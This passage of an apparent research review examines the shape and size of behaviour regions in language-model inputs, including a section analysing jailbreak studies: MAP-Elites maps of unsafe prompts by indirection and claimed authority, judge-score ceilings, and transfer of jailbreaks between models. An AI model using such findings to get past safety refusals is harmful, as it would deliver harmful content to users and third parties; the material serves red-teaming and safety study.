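|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 8 points |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 6 points |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 10 points |

Zhu and colleagues describe FiNER as smooth and the other two tasks as rugged. They call the range the distance at which accuracies become effectively uncorrelated, but under their formula the correlation at that distance is still e⁻¹, or 37%. The correlation falls to 5% at three times the range, which for FiNER is about 2, the largest distance their measure allows.

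The smoothness is compatible with the sharp jumps in accuracy that Sclar and colleagues found. Removing a colon barely changes the meaning of a prompt, so two formats that differ only by a colon would be almost zero distance apart, and any jump between them would count towards c₀. The semivariogram measures how accuracy varies with meaning, averaged over many pairs, and this averaging can hide a few sharp jumps.

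The sample is also biased, because Zhu and colleagues included only prompts that had at some point been among the best two in a search. Three methods, three runs of each, ten rounds per run and three new prompts per round would give 270 candidates for each task, of which 58 to 96 entered the sample. The sample therefore leaves out the failures, which are the prompts most likely to lie in a low-scoring region between two good ones.

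Selection affects the short distances too. The search often made new prompts by editing good ones, so many close pairs are probably a prompt and its edited version that both survived selection. Pairs in which the edit ruined the prompt would mostly be missing, which would make the landscape look smoother than it is. Leaving out poor prompts also reduces the difference between distant prompts, so the net effect on the range is hard to predict.

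Even an unbiased semivariogram could not show how many connected pieces a region has. Accuracy can change smoothly and still fall outside the tolerance on every path between two groups of prompts, which leaves them disconnected. A path can connect two prompts even if accuracy fluctuates sharply along it, as long as accuracy stays within the tolerance.

### A direct test on text

A direct test would search for paths and check the model's behaviour at every string along each path. It could use the same kinds of prompt pairs as the proposed embedding test and the same 90% threshold for the shared answer.

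The search could have three stages:

1. For pairs up to ten edits apart, test every string on the direct routes. This takes at most 1,024 runs of the model and gives a definite answer for those routes.
2. If they are all blocked, search outwards from both prompts. At each step, try 200 single-token edits, keep the ones that preserve the answer, and favour those that bring the two ends closer together. Stop after a fixed budget, such as 50,000 runs.
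3. Repeat the search using only readable strings, with readability judged by a separate language model against a threshold set in advance.

The search budget matters because a ten-token prompt has almost 1.3 million single-token substitutions in Llama-3.1-8B. If 3% of them were harmless, as with the optimised strings in Pythia, 200 random proposals would include about six harmless ones. Random proposals would rarely move towards the target prompt, so the search should also propose tokens from that prompt.

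Comparing paraphrases with matched random pairs would show whether shared meaning makes a path easier to find. For every pair of paraphrases, the experimenter would draw a random pair of unrelated questions with the same answer, similar lengths, similar answer probabilities and the same number of edits between them. Without this matching, paraphrases might connect more often because they have more words in common. A third group could pair ordinary prompts with their evil twins, matched in the same way.

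The search also needs a test case with known gaps, such as the artificial rule that the first and last tokens must match. Under this rule, a search that replaces only one token at a time should never connect two strings with different first tokens.

Testing the search on a small model could show how often it misses paths that exist. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) scored every possible prompt up to a set length for models that predict binary sequences, and found many prompts almost as good as the best. There are only about 2.1 million binary strings of up to 20 symbols, so an experimenter could score them all, count the connected pieces exactly, and then run the budgeted search on pairs known to be connected.

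For a full-sized language model, a failed search would not settle whether a path exists. The experimenter should therefore report the share of pairs connected at several budgets, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 runs. If that share is still rising at the largest budget, many of the remaining failures are probably due to the search missing paths that exist. If it has levelled off for unrelated questions but not for paraphrases, that would be some evidence that gaps in the region correspond to differences in meaning.

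## What do the regions of unsafe answers look like?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Collections of jailbreaks now hold many thousands of examples. They are the best available evidence on the shape of a behaviour region in text, though researchers built most of them to measure how often attacks succeed.

### Isolated points or extended regions

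Benchmarks usually treat jailbreaks as a list and report the share that worked. This suggests that unsafe prompts are isolated points surrounded by refusals, which a developer could remove one at a time. Unsafe prompts may instead form extended regions, in which case blocking one leaves many similar prompts that still work.

The first picture, of isolated points, can't be literally true in a continuous space. If an input produces a harmful answer with a loss strictly below the tolerance, all inputs close enough to it do too. Isolated points are possible in token space, but even the fragile optimised strings from the previous section seem to have had thousands of neighbours with the same effect.

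The dispute is therefore about size and shape. Counting how many of a jailbreak's neighbours also work measures size, while determining shape requires searching for paths between jailbreaks. The jailbreaks could form several broad, separate regions, or one connected region so thin that a small change can easily move a prompt outside it.

The answer also depends on how broadly the behaviour is defined. "Gives an unsafe answer" covers fraud, violence and many other subjects. To connect a jailbreak about one subject to a jailbreak about another, a path would have to pass through hybrid inputs that all get an unsafe answer about something. The region for "answers this particular harmful request" is much smaller and may itself be split into separate pieces.

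### A map of unsafe prompts

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that failures occupy extended regions, which they call behavioural attraction basins, where diverse prompts lead to similar failures. To look for these basins, they placed prompts on a square map. One axis measures how indirect the prompt is, from a plain request (0) to a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one (1). The other measures how much authority the prompt claims, from none (0) to that of an administrator or expert (1). A language model scored each prompt on both axes, and a grid divided the map into 625 cells (25 × 25).

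Their program started with 100 prompts covering ten kinds of harm. It repeatedly took a prompt from the map, rewrote it, sent the new version to the target model and placed it in the appropriate cell. Two other models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the answer from 0 to 1 for each kind of harm, and the highest of the ten ratings became the prompt's score.

Each cell kept only its best-scoring prompt, which is the central rule of the search method, MAP-Elites. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page by one of the method's inventors, compares the cells to ecological niches, where each newcomer competes with the current occupant.

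After 15,000 rewrites per model, Munshi and colleagues defined a basin as a contiguous region of cells scoring above 0.5:

| Model | Filled cells | Cells above 0.5 | Share of filled cells | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

They describe Llama-3-8B's map as a single, massive basin. GPT-OSS-20B's map is a mosaic. Most of its unsafe cells are in the corner where prompts are direct and claim little or moderate authority, and along the edge where prompts claim the most authority.

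### From cells to prompts

Neighbours on this map may not be neighbours in token space. Munshi and colleagues say that their claims about continuity, including a theorem about input filters, apply to the map's coordinates and to sentence embeddings, not to token edits. Two prompts in adjacent cells are about equally indirect and claim about the same authority, but one may concern fraud and the other malware, and they may have no words in common. Some neighbours are probably related by rewriting, since half of the rewrites shifted a prompt along one of the axes. Even so, a row of unsafe cells is not a path through token space, because the map leaves out all the prompts between one cell's prompt and the next.

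Reducing a prompt to two numbers can also make separate regions look connected. Two groups of jailbreaks with no path between them can land in the same cells, just as two floors of a building overlap on a street map. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that the projection loses information and that the true region probably has more dimensions.

Gaps on the map aren't reliable evidence of separate regions either. A continuous projection can't split a connected region, so a gap all the way across a complete map would be evidence of separate pieces if prompts varied continuously. But text changes in discrete steps, and adding a single job title could move a prompt several cells. The maps are also incomplete. The search left 398 of the 625 cells empty for GPT-OSS-20B, so its map could look fragmented even if the region were connected.

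The rule of keeping the best prompt causes a different problem, because a cell with more attempts has more chances to turn unsafe. Spread evenly over Llama-3-8B's 394 filled cells, 15,000 attempts come to about 38 per cell. If only 7% of the prompts in each cell were unsafe, and they were scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.93³⁸ ≈ 94%,

which is the share of unsafe cells on the real map. The 7% is not an estimate, because the attempts were neither evenly spread nor random. But it shows that an almost entirely unsafe map is compatible with most prompts being safe. In a baseline that tried prompts at random, the same budget filled only 33 cells, about 450 attempts for each, and 30 of them ended up above 0.5.

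Chance also affects the results because Munshi and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness. A prompt that worked once by luck can keep its cell for the rest of the run.

The proportion of unsafe cells depends on the search method as well as the model. On GPT-OSS-20B, a rival method called PAIR filled 395 cells, and only 73 of them (18.5%) scored above 0.5. Munshi and colleagues count this in favour of MAP-Elites, which found twice as many unsafe cells. At least one of the baseline figures must be wrong, because another method, GCG, is listed with 173 unsafe cells on Llama-3-8B but filled only 45 cells (7.2% of the map).

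### Would the basins appear by chance?

A contiguous group of cells means little without a comparison with chance. Llama-3-8B's 370 unsafe cells cover 59% of the square, almost exactly the density at which a giant cluster appears on a randomly filled square grid. Large clusters would therefore be likely even if the unsafe cells were scattered at random. If cells touching only at a corner also count as neighbours, the critical density falls to about 41%, and nearly all of the randomly scattered cells would join up.

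A fairer comparison would shuffle the scores among the filled cells, which may cluster for reasons unrelated to safety. Only 24 of Llama-3-8B's filled cells are safe, so shuffling would hardly change its map, and its single massive basin mostly reflects which cells the search filled. GPT-OSS-20B is a better test because its unsafe cells cover 23% of the square, well below either critical density. If they form larger clusters than in the shuffled maps, then prompts with similar framing tend to have similar effects.

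All three maps also have horizontal bands of lower scores. On Llama-3-8B's map, the bands lie at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. This map has only 24 safe cells, and three complete rows would contain 75, so the bands can't cut the basin into layers unless many of their cells are empty.

Munshi and colleagues suggest that the bands mark thresholds at which models recognise authority. The scorer could also cause them, because the same scorer placed the prompts on every map. If it rarely gives certain values, the corresponding rows contain few attempts, and the highest score among few attempts tends to be low. GPT-5-Mini's map also has bands, although none of its answers scored above 0.5 at any level of claimed authority.

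The maps don't show "attraction" in the mathematical sense, where a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same place. Two cells can both score 1.0 when one prompt led to advice on fraud and the other to hate speech, so similar scores don't show that diverse prompts converge on similar answers. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports some evidence that answers to jailbreaks are alike. For most of the models tested, one type of jailbreak made safe answers more similar to one another and brought safe and unsafe answers closer together. But those prompts all used the same type of jailbreak, so the answers may have been similar because the prompts were similar.

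### A ceiling of exactly 0.50

GPT-5-Mini's highest score was exactly 0.50 in all four searches that Munshi and colleagues ran on it, including the random one. They call this a hard ceiling and attribute it to a stronger alignment mechanism. The scoring offers a simpler explanation for the number. The judges return a vote (safe or unsafe) and a confidence for each kind of harm, and the two have equal weight, which suggests the formula

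score = ½ × vote + ½ × confidence,

where the vote is 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. An answer that both judges call safe could then never score more than 0.50. GPT-OSS-20B had the same ceiling in the one search that found no unsafe cells for it: GCG filled 217 cells, and the highest score was again exactly 0.50.

If this is right, the ceiling means only that the judges never voted "unsafe", and we can't infer from it how close GPT-5-Mini came to a harmful answer. The mean of 0.47 could even be a good sign. If a judge reports its confidence in its own verdict, a refusal it is certain is safe would score 0.50, so the model's seemingly moderate scores would reflect the judges' confidence that it had behaved well.

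This objection does not weaken the finding that no cells were unsafe. Keeping the maximum strengthens that finding, because a single unsafe answer in 15,000 attempts would have put a cell above 0.5. If the attempts had been independent, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 5,000 prompts of this kind get an unsafe answer.

Prompts that rare can still form a large connected region. In the random model of 20-token prompts, a giant cluster forms once the density exceeds about one in 2 million. The target, GPT-5-Mini, also rewrote the prompts and scored them on the two axes, so the search may have missed prompts that it would refuse to write.

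### Paths and internal states

A path between two jailbreaks is more direct evidence of connectivity than a map. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two paths between a pair of images that each elicit a harmful answer from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text. On the straight line between the images, the loss peaked at 5.26 and the jailbreak worked at 12 of 21 points, while on a curved path the loss stayed near zero and the jailbreak worked at all 21. This example uses only one pair, but it extends the pattern from image classifiers to a model that writes text. It does not show that text prompts are connected, because images, unlike text, are continuous inputs.

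Researchers studying activation space have mostly asked whether jailbreaks lie apart from harmless prompts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that a lightweight classifier could reliably separate the two using internal states from early layers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that jailbreaks and harmless prompts become effectively inseparable at any single layer once the attacker adapts to the defence. Both findings can be true, because the classifier learned from jailbreaks already in circulation and may have learned to recognise their style.

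The second paper instead follows each prompt through the layers and records which harmless prompts are closest to it. Jailbreaks alternate between resembling harmful requests and resembling harmless ones as they pass through the layers.

None of this shows whether the jailbreaks form one connected region. A classifier can separate them from harmless prompts even if they fall into dozens of distant clusters. Each group could also be connected even if the two overlap at some layer.

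### Do different models share their unsafe regions?

Many jailbreaks that work on one model also work on others, though not consistently, which suggests that unsafe regions are not just accidents of one model's training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a pattern in which jailbreaks transfer, using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

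Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They call the mean of the ten scores the prompt's strength on that model, and the maximum its success.

The region defined by the mean lies inside the region defined by the maximum. Any prompt with a mean of at least 0.5 also has a maximum of at least 0.5, but a prompt that works once in ten tries may reach 0.5 only on the maximum. Using the maximum can therefore enlarge the region, much as raising the tolerance does.

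Angell and colleagues measured how similar two models are using 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest internal states in each model, at a layer 80% of the way through. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs on both models' lists, divided by the number on at least one. Because the instructions are harmless, the measure should not depend on how the models refuse.

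They then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another. Their statistic is the probability that a prompt that succeeds on the second model was stronger on the first model than a prompt that fails on the second, so 0.5 is chance. Pairs of highly similar models never had a low value. Some dissimilar pairs also had high values, so similarity is not the only thing that makes jailbreaks transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

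This statistic measures ranking, not the overlap between regions. It can be high even if only a few prompts work on the second model, as long as they were among the strongest on the first. Some strategies may also work better than others on nearly every model, which would raise the value for all pairs but wouldn't explain why pairs of similar models have higher values.

Similar models might share jailbreaks for some other reason, such as overlapping training data, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly. In three experiments, they trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of each instruction's 100 neighbours to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though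 the training included none of that model's answers to harmful requests. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations that models have in common.

Part of this effect could come from the imitator's own refusals, which were included in the training data to preserve its safety training. If they made the imitator harder to jailbreak, fewer prompts would count as strong on it, and those that did would tend to work on most models. Their average success on the imitated model would then rise even if the two models' unsafe regions had not become more alike. A useful control would be to train the imitator on its own answers to the same harmless instructions, with the same refusals.

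Even a large overlap would not mean that the regions have the same shape. Suppose a chain of 20 intermediate prompts connects two jailbreaks in one model, and each prompt has an independent 95% chance of working on a second model. All 20 would work there with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real failures would probably be correlated, and another path might avoid them, so an experimenter would have to search for paths in both models.

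Comparing maps between models would be even less informative. Munshi and colleagues measured how much the unsafe cells of five other models overlap, but two models can share an unsafe cell without sharing a jailbreak, because the cell may contain a different prompt for each model.

All of these comparisons depend on the judge. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often count an answer as a successful jailbreak because it is not a refusal, even when it contains nothing harmful. This mistake makes unsafe regions look larger and more widely shared than they are, and it can create false connections through prompts that only get a useless answer. Munshi and colleagues list having people validate their two judges as a next step.

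## What do regions of odd behaviour look like, and how large are they?

Some inputs make a language model behave strangely even though no attacker designed them. The best-known examples contain glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. They exist because developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A username that is common in the first collection gets its own token, but if it is missing from the second, training barely adjusts that token's embedding.

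### Tokens that a model cannot repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, discovered glitch tokens by accident. They had clustered the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and were looking up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

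They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, and a second round with ChatGPT cut these to 374. Of these, 241 were "merely confused", often fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 (later 141) led to evasions, insults, unrelated words or the spelling of some other word.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to use a model's weights to find candidate tokens. One clue is the length of a token's embedding. Many training procedures shrink all the weights slightly at every step, and only tokens that occur in the text receive updates that counteract the shrinking. The embedding of a token that never occurs therefore ends up close to zero.

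This clue fails in models that use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so Land and Bartolo used direction instead. Training lowers the score of every token that is not the correct next one. Tokens that are never correct all get pushed in roughly the same direction. If u is the average vector of some tokens known to be unused, the cosine distance

1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

is small for a token whose vector e points the same way.

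Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that should make a model repeat the token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt. In OLMo, they confirmed 175 tokens this way, compared with 191 when they tested the whole vocabulary. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of a vocabulary, though the count ranged from 6 in Jamba to 3,161 in Gemma 2B.

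Much higher counts are available for newer models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary failed at least one task. The table compares some of these figures with the earlier ones:

| Model | Test | Tokens that fail | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
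| GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Repetition, counting only bizarre failures | 133 | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Probability below 1%, top suspects only | 556 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exact repetition | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Repetition, spelling and counting | 22,026 | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Exact repetition | 16,884 | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Repetition, spelling and counting | 29,451 | 11.9% |

The two Llama models have vocabularies of the same size, but the exact repetition test flags 21 times as many tokens as the test for a probability below 1%. The difference between the tests probably explains most of this gap. A model that gives the right token a probability of 40% can fail to repeat it, even though 40% is far above Land and Bartolo's cutoff. The size of the region depends on the tolerance here too.

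The broad tests also seem to catch common tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used the same three tasks on seven models and found 7,895 glitch tokens. These made up more than 2% of the tokens in three widely used datasets of instructions and conversations. Tokens absent from training would be unlikely to appear so often in ordinary text, and one example for Vicuna is "doesn", the start of "doesn't".

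The figures for 2026 are therefore not evidence that under-trained tokens have become more common. Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitches in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but these reports are forum posts about particular cases, not counts.

### Do glitch tokens lie together?

Li and colleagues report that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional map of Llama 2 7B's 4,096-dimensional embeddings, but reducing the dimensions this much can make groups look tighter or further apart than they are. A detector they built on this idea found an average of 63% of the glitch tokens across eight models.

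The cluster's position also varies between models. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins report that the odd tokens were the ones closest to the centroid (the average of all token embeddings) in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but tended to be the furthest from it in the largest GPT-2.

Even in the smallest GPT-2, some of the 141 listed glitch tokens are far from the centroid of the token embeddings, while others are close to it. The average token is 3.39 from the centroid, but " externalToEVA" is 1.53 away and "soDeliveryDate" is 5.41 away, so these two are at least 3.88 apart. The list comes from tests on ChatGPT and GPT-3, whose embeddings are not public, so one or both tokens may not be glitches in GPT-2. Rumbelow and Watkins tested 85 of the listed tokens on GPT-2 by giving it three examples of repetition and then one of the tokens. The smallest version repeated 21% of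 them and the largest repeated 51%.

Land and Bartolo explain why some clustering should occur. Training affects all unseen tokens in the same way, so their vectors end up short or pointing in the same direction, even if the model responds to them differently. A cluster of embeddings therefore need not be a connected region of behaviour. To test whether it is, an experimenter would have to feed the model vectors that lie between the embeddings of two glitch tokens and check whether the odd behaviour persists.

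In token space, a region of odd behaviour can be connected trivially, because prompts that differ in one token are neighbours. If every prompt is "Please repeat the string" followed by one token, all the prompts on which the model fails are neighbours, just as one-token prompts are, wherever the tokens' embeddings lie. Among longer prompts, this connects only those that differ in that single token.

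A small change can also move an input out of the region. Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same text, and choosing the best split for each fixed 85% of the failures on average. In one example, the single token "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, made a model describe a game about building forts. Splitting the token restored the right topic. The strange behaviour therefore usually depends on the token's embedding rather than the characters it stands for.

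### Vectors that match no token

Glitch tokens have embeddings that training barely changed, but they are still in the vocabulary. In *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins (2023) explored the rest of GPT-J's embedding space, where there are no tokens. He put an arbitrary vector where a word's embedding would go, asked the model for a typical definition of that "word", and recorded the answer.

The answers were fluent and depended on the vector's distance from the centroid. GPT-J's real tokens lie about 1.0 from the centroid on average. At other distances, a few topics kept recurring, such as holes, small flat yellowish-white things, and people who do not belong to a particular group. Watkins describes the space as layered into shells around the centroid, each with its own typical topics.

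He also studied how definitions change along lines from one token to another, in *Mapping the semantic void II*, and as random displacements move a vector away from its starting point, in *Mapping the semantic void III*. Following lines between tokens comes closer to testing connectivity than sampling the shells does, because random samples don't show what happens between them. A topic that recurs at one distance could come from a connected layer or from thousands of separate patches at that distance.

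Some of the answers may reveal little about the vectors. When the prompt has nothing between the quotation marks, GPT-J defines the missing word as "A person who is a member of a group." A similar definition for an arbitrary vector may be what the model writes when it has no useful information.

The architecture could also produce part of the layering. Each layer of a transformer rescales its input vectors to a standard size before processing them. Lengthening an already very long vector therefore changes little, so a behaviour region far from the centroid can stretch outwards indefinitely. This would explain why answers stop changing much at large distances, but not why they settle on particular topics.

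GPT-J is a small model by current standards and was never trained to be a chatbot. Watkins later repeated the exercise on fifteen other models of this kind from four families, and *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* reports many of the same outputs, so the pattern is not an accident of one training run. He offers no firm explanation, and a commenter on a related post, *Phallocentricity in GPT-J's bizarre stratified ontology*, objected that the method leaves a lot of room to pick out eye-catching patterns. A fair test would fix the list of topics in advance and count how often they appear in new samples, with the answers to an empty prompt as a baseline.

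These experiments also show why volume is a poor measure of a region's size. In 4,096 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 takes up only

(1/5)⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 10⁻²⁸⁶³

of a ball of radius 5. Measured by volume, nearly all of embedding space is far from any token. A behaviour could fill almost the whole space and still never occur in practice.

### Size as a probability

A more useful measure is how often the model would meet the region. Let D be a distribution of inputs, such as the prompts that users send in a month. The size of a behaviour region R is then the probability that an input x drawn from D falls inside it:

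P(R) = Pr(x ∈ R), with x drawn from D.

We can estimate P(R), the probability that a randomly drawn input shows the behaviour, by drawing many inputs and counting how many show it. If P(R) is 10⁻⁹, we need about 3 billion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and treats this kind of sampling as infeasible for them.

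Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution, D′, in which the behaviour is more common. It gives each input x a weight of D(x)/D′(x) if x is in R and zero otherwise, then averages these weights to estimate P(R). If D′ makes a certain glitch token 1,000 times more common, each failure the token causes counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that this method has to find actual inputs that trigger the behaviour. If such inputs are too hard to find, the estimate will probably be zero.

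Connectivity matters because a search that moves by small changes can get stuck in one piece of the region. Suppose the region has one piece with probability 10⁻⁷ and another with probability 4 × 10⁻⁷. A search confined to the first piece would estimate the region's total probability as five times too low. Its sample would not show the error, since repeated runs from the same starting point could agree closely.

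Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, works without needing to find a trigger. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the activations, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the part of activation space that would produce the rare output. For a behaviour such as "the most likely next token is t", they call this part the acceptance region.

In the activation space just before the token scores, every acceptance region is connected because the scores are linear functions of the activation, as they were at the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. The prompts whose activations fall in one of these regions can still form any number of separate pieces.

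Their first method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation into a part along a direction chosen for the target token and a remainder. It then pairs each first part with every remainder, which turns 10,000 samples into 100 million combinations, enough to include some very rare ones.

The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but it only ensures that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that this can bias the estimate when the activations are not Gaussian. For example, if points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, their coordinates u and v are uncorrelated, and each exceeds 0.8 about 20% of the time. Recombining them independently would produce points where both exceed 0.8 about 4% of the time, but no such point lies on the circle, because 0.8² + 0.8² is greater than 1.

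### Forecasting from a small sample

A model can have a measurable probability of producing a behaviour even if it never does so in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, and they forecast the fraction of queries for which it exceeds a threshold τ.

This fraction is the size of a behaviour region. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the elicitation probability, a threshold of τ corresponds to a tolerance of δ = −ln τ. A threshold of 10% gives δ ≈ 2.30.

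The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. In many distributions, the upper tail falls off roughly exponentially. If −ln(loss) has such a tail, the size of the region is proportional to a power of δ, so two points on the tail are enough for a rough extrapolation.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The elicitation probability exceeds 10⁻⁶ for 100 of them and 10⁻⁴ for ten. These thresholds correspond to tolerances of 13.82 and 9.21, so dividing the tolerance by 1.5 makes the region ten times smaller. The exponent is therefore ln 10 / ln 1.5 ≈ 5.68, and

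size(δ) ≈ 0.01 × (δ/9.21)^5.68.

At δ = 2.30, this gives about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, or one query in 260,000. On the same curve, the worst of the 1,000 test queries would have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, so testing alone would give no sign that any query exceeds 10%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the formula for the next step. If the model receives n independent queries, the probability that at least one exceeds the threshold is

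1 − (1 − size)ⁿ.

For a million queries, the answer is about 98%.

The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If six test queries had exceeded 10⁻⁴ instead of ten, which could easily happen by chance, the estimated size would fall to 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the 98% to 33%. A real forecast should therefore fit a line through many points and report the uncertainty.

The assumed shape of the tail matters even more. A bell curve for −ln(loss) through the original two points would put the size at about 2 × 10⁻⁹, around 2,000 times lower than the exponential tail does. Jones and colleagues saw a similar problem in their experiments, where a log-normal model moderately underestimated the most extreme elicitation probabilities and so severely underestimated how often queries crossed the threshold. Their own method effectively predicted the frequency of behaviours that had not appeared in the evaluation.

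Glitch tokens could still make such a forecast wrong, because extrapolation works only if the rare cases are more extreme versions of the common ones. For example, a token that occurs in one query in a million might raise the elicitation probability to 90%. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it, and queries without the token would show no trace of its effect.

### Large regions in pieces, tiny regions in one

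A region's size does not determine whether it is connected. Three artificial rules for 20-token prompts show this, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a path that may replace one token at a time:

| The model shows the behaviour when | Share of all prompts | Connected pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The first 19 tokens match a fixed string | 10⁻⁹⁵ | 1 |
| The token numbers add up to a multiple of 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁹⁵ |
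| The number of tokens from the first half of the vocabulary is not exactly ten | 82% | 2 |

Under the first rule, only the last token can vary, so every member is one edit from every other. The second rule works like a checksum. If tokens are numbered from 0 to 99,999, replacing any token with a different one changes the sum by less than 100,000 and breaks the rule. Every member is therefore isolated, even though this region is 10⁹⁰ times larger than the first.

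The third region contains most prompts, but it is split in two. Prompts with fewer than ten tokens from the first half of the vocabulary form one piece, and prompts with more than ten form the other. One edit changes this count by at most one, so any path between the pieces must pass through a prompt with exactly ten, which is outside the region. A region containing the same share of prompts, chosen at random, would almost certainly be connected.

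Unlike connectivity, size also depends on D. Many glitch tokens, such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", look like labels from the internal software of online shops. A model that answers questions about cooking might never receive that token, while one that processes a retailer's product database could receive it thousands of times a day. If the two models were identical, the region would have the same pieces in both, but its probability could differ by many orders of magnitude.

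## What does connectivity reveal about how a model works inside?

Researchers often try to find out what a single unit or a direction in a network's activation space responds to by searching for an input that activates it as strongly as possible. The property it detects is called a feature.

In an image model, a single image found by this search can mislead, because any of its properties could be the one that matters. If a whole connected family of images activates the feature equally, most of those properties can vary without changing the activation. For example, an almost barrier-free path in GoogLeNet joins the synthetic image that partly resembles golf balls to the one that looks like noise. Someone who saw only the first image might conclude that an image must contain something round and dimpled to produce the same response.

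Vrabel and colleagues therefore propose to find many such inputs, connect them, and explore the whole family. Two examples would be enough to rule out a property, even without a path between them. A path also shows which properties can replace one another. For example, the round shape might fade while a fine pattern grows and the activation stays the same.

The number of separate pieces in the family can also help show whether a unit detects distinct patterns or variants of one. Suppose a unit detects two patterns, and its activation on an input x of length 1 is the larger of a · x and b · x, where a and b are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A search will find only one of them. Any path between a and b must cross inputs on which the two scores are equal, where the activation is at most 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The inputs with an activation of at least 0.8 therefore form two pieces, which suggests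 that the unit has two separate triggers. If a and b were only 30 degrees apart, the activation could stay above 0.96 along a path between them, and it would make more sense to call them variants of one feature.

Vrabel and colleagues plan to do this in future work on image models. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025), a post on GPT-2, points to a related method by Benfenati and colleagues (2024), which uses a network's derivatives to follow paths through input space that keep the output the same or similar. That work mostly covers image models and BERT, an early text model.

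### Plateaus around internal states

Most of the evidence on text models comes from activation space. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the internal state of GPT-2 small after the first layer, at the last position of a ten-token passage, and rotated it in a random direction. The output probabilities, compared by KL divergence, barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by 68% of its length. Artificial states drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau around them.

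Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real state to another. They used five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For two prompts with last-position states A and B after the first layer, they ran the model on the first prompt and replaced its state with the blend

A + α(B − A)

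for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. They then measured d(α), the distance between the model's final state and its original final state, and divided it by d(1), the distance at the end of the line.

Qwen2-0.5B predicts "quiet" after "The house at the end of the street was very", and "a" if the last word is "in" instead. As the last word changed from "very" to "in", the final state hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. In a sentence about a dusty book, the final state moved at a nearly constant rate as the last word changed from "mist" to "dust".

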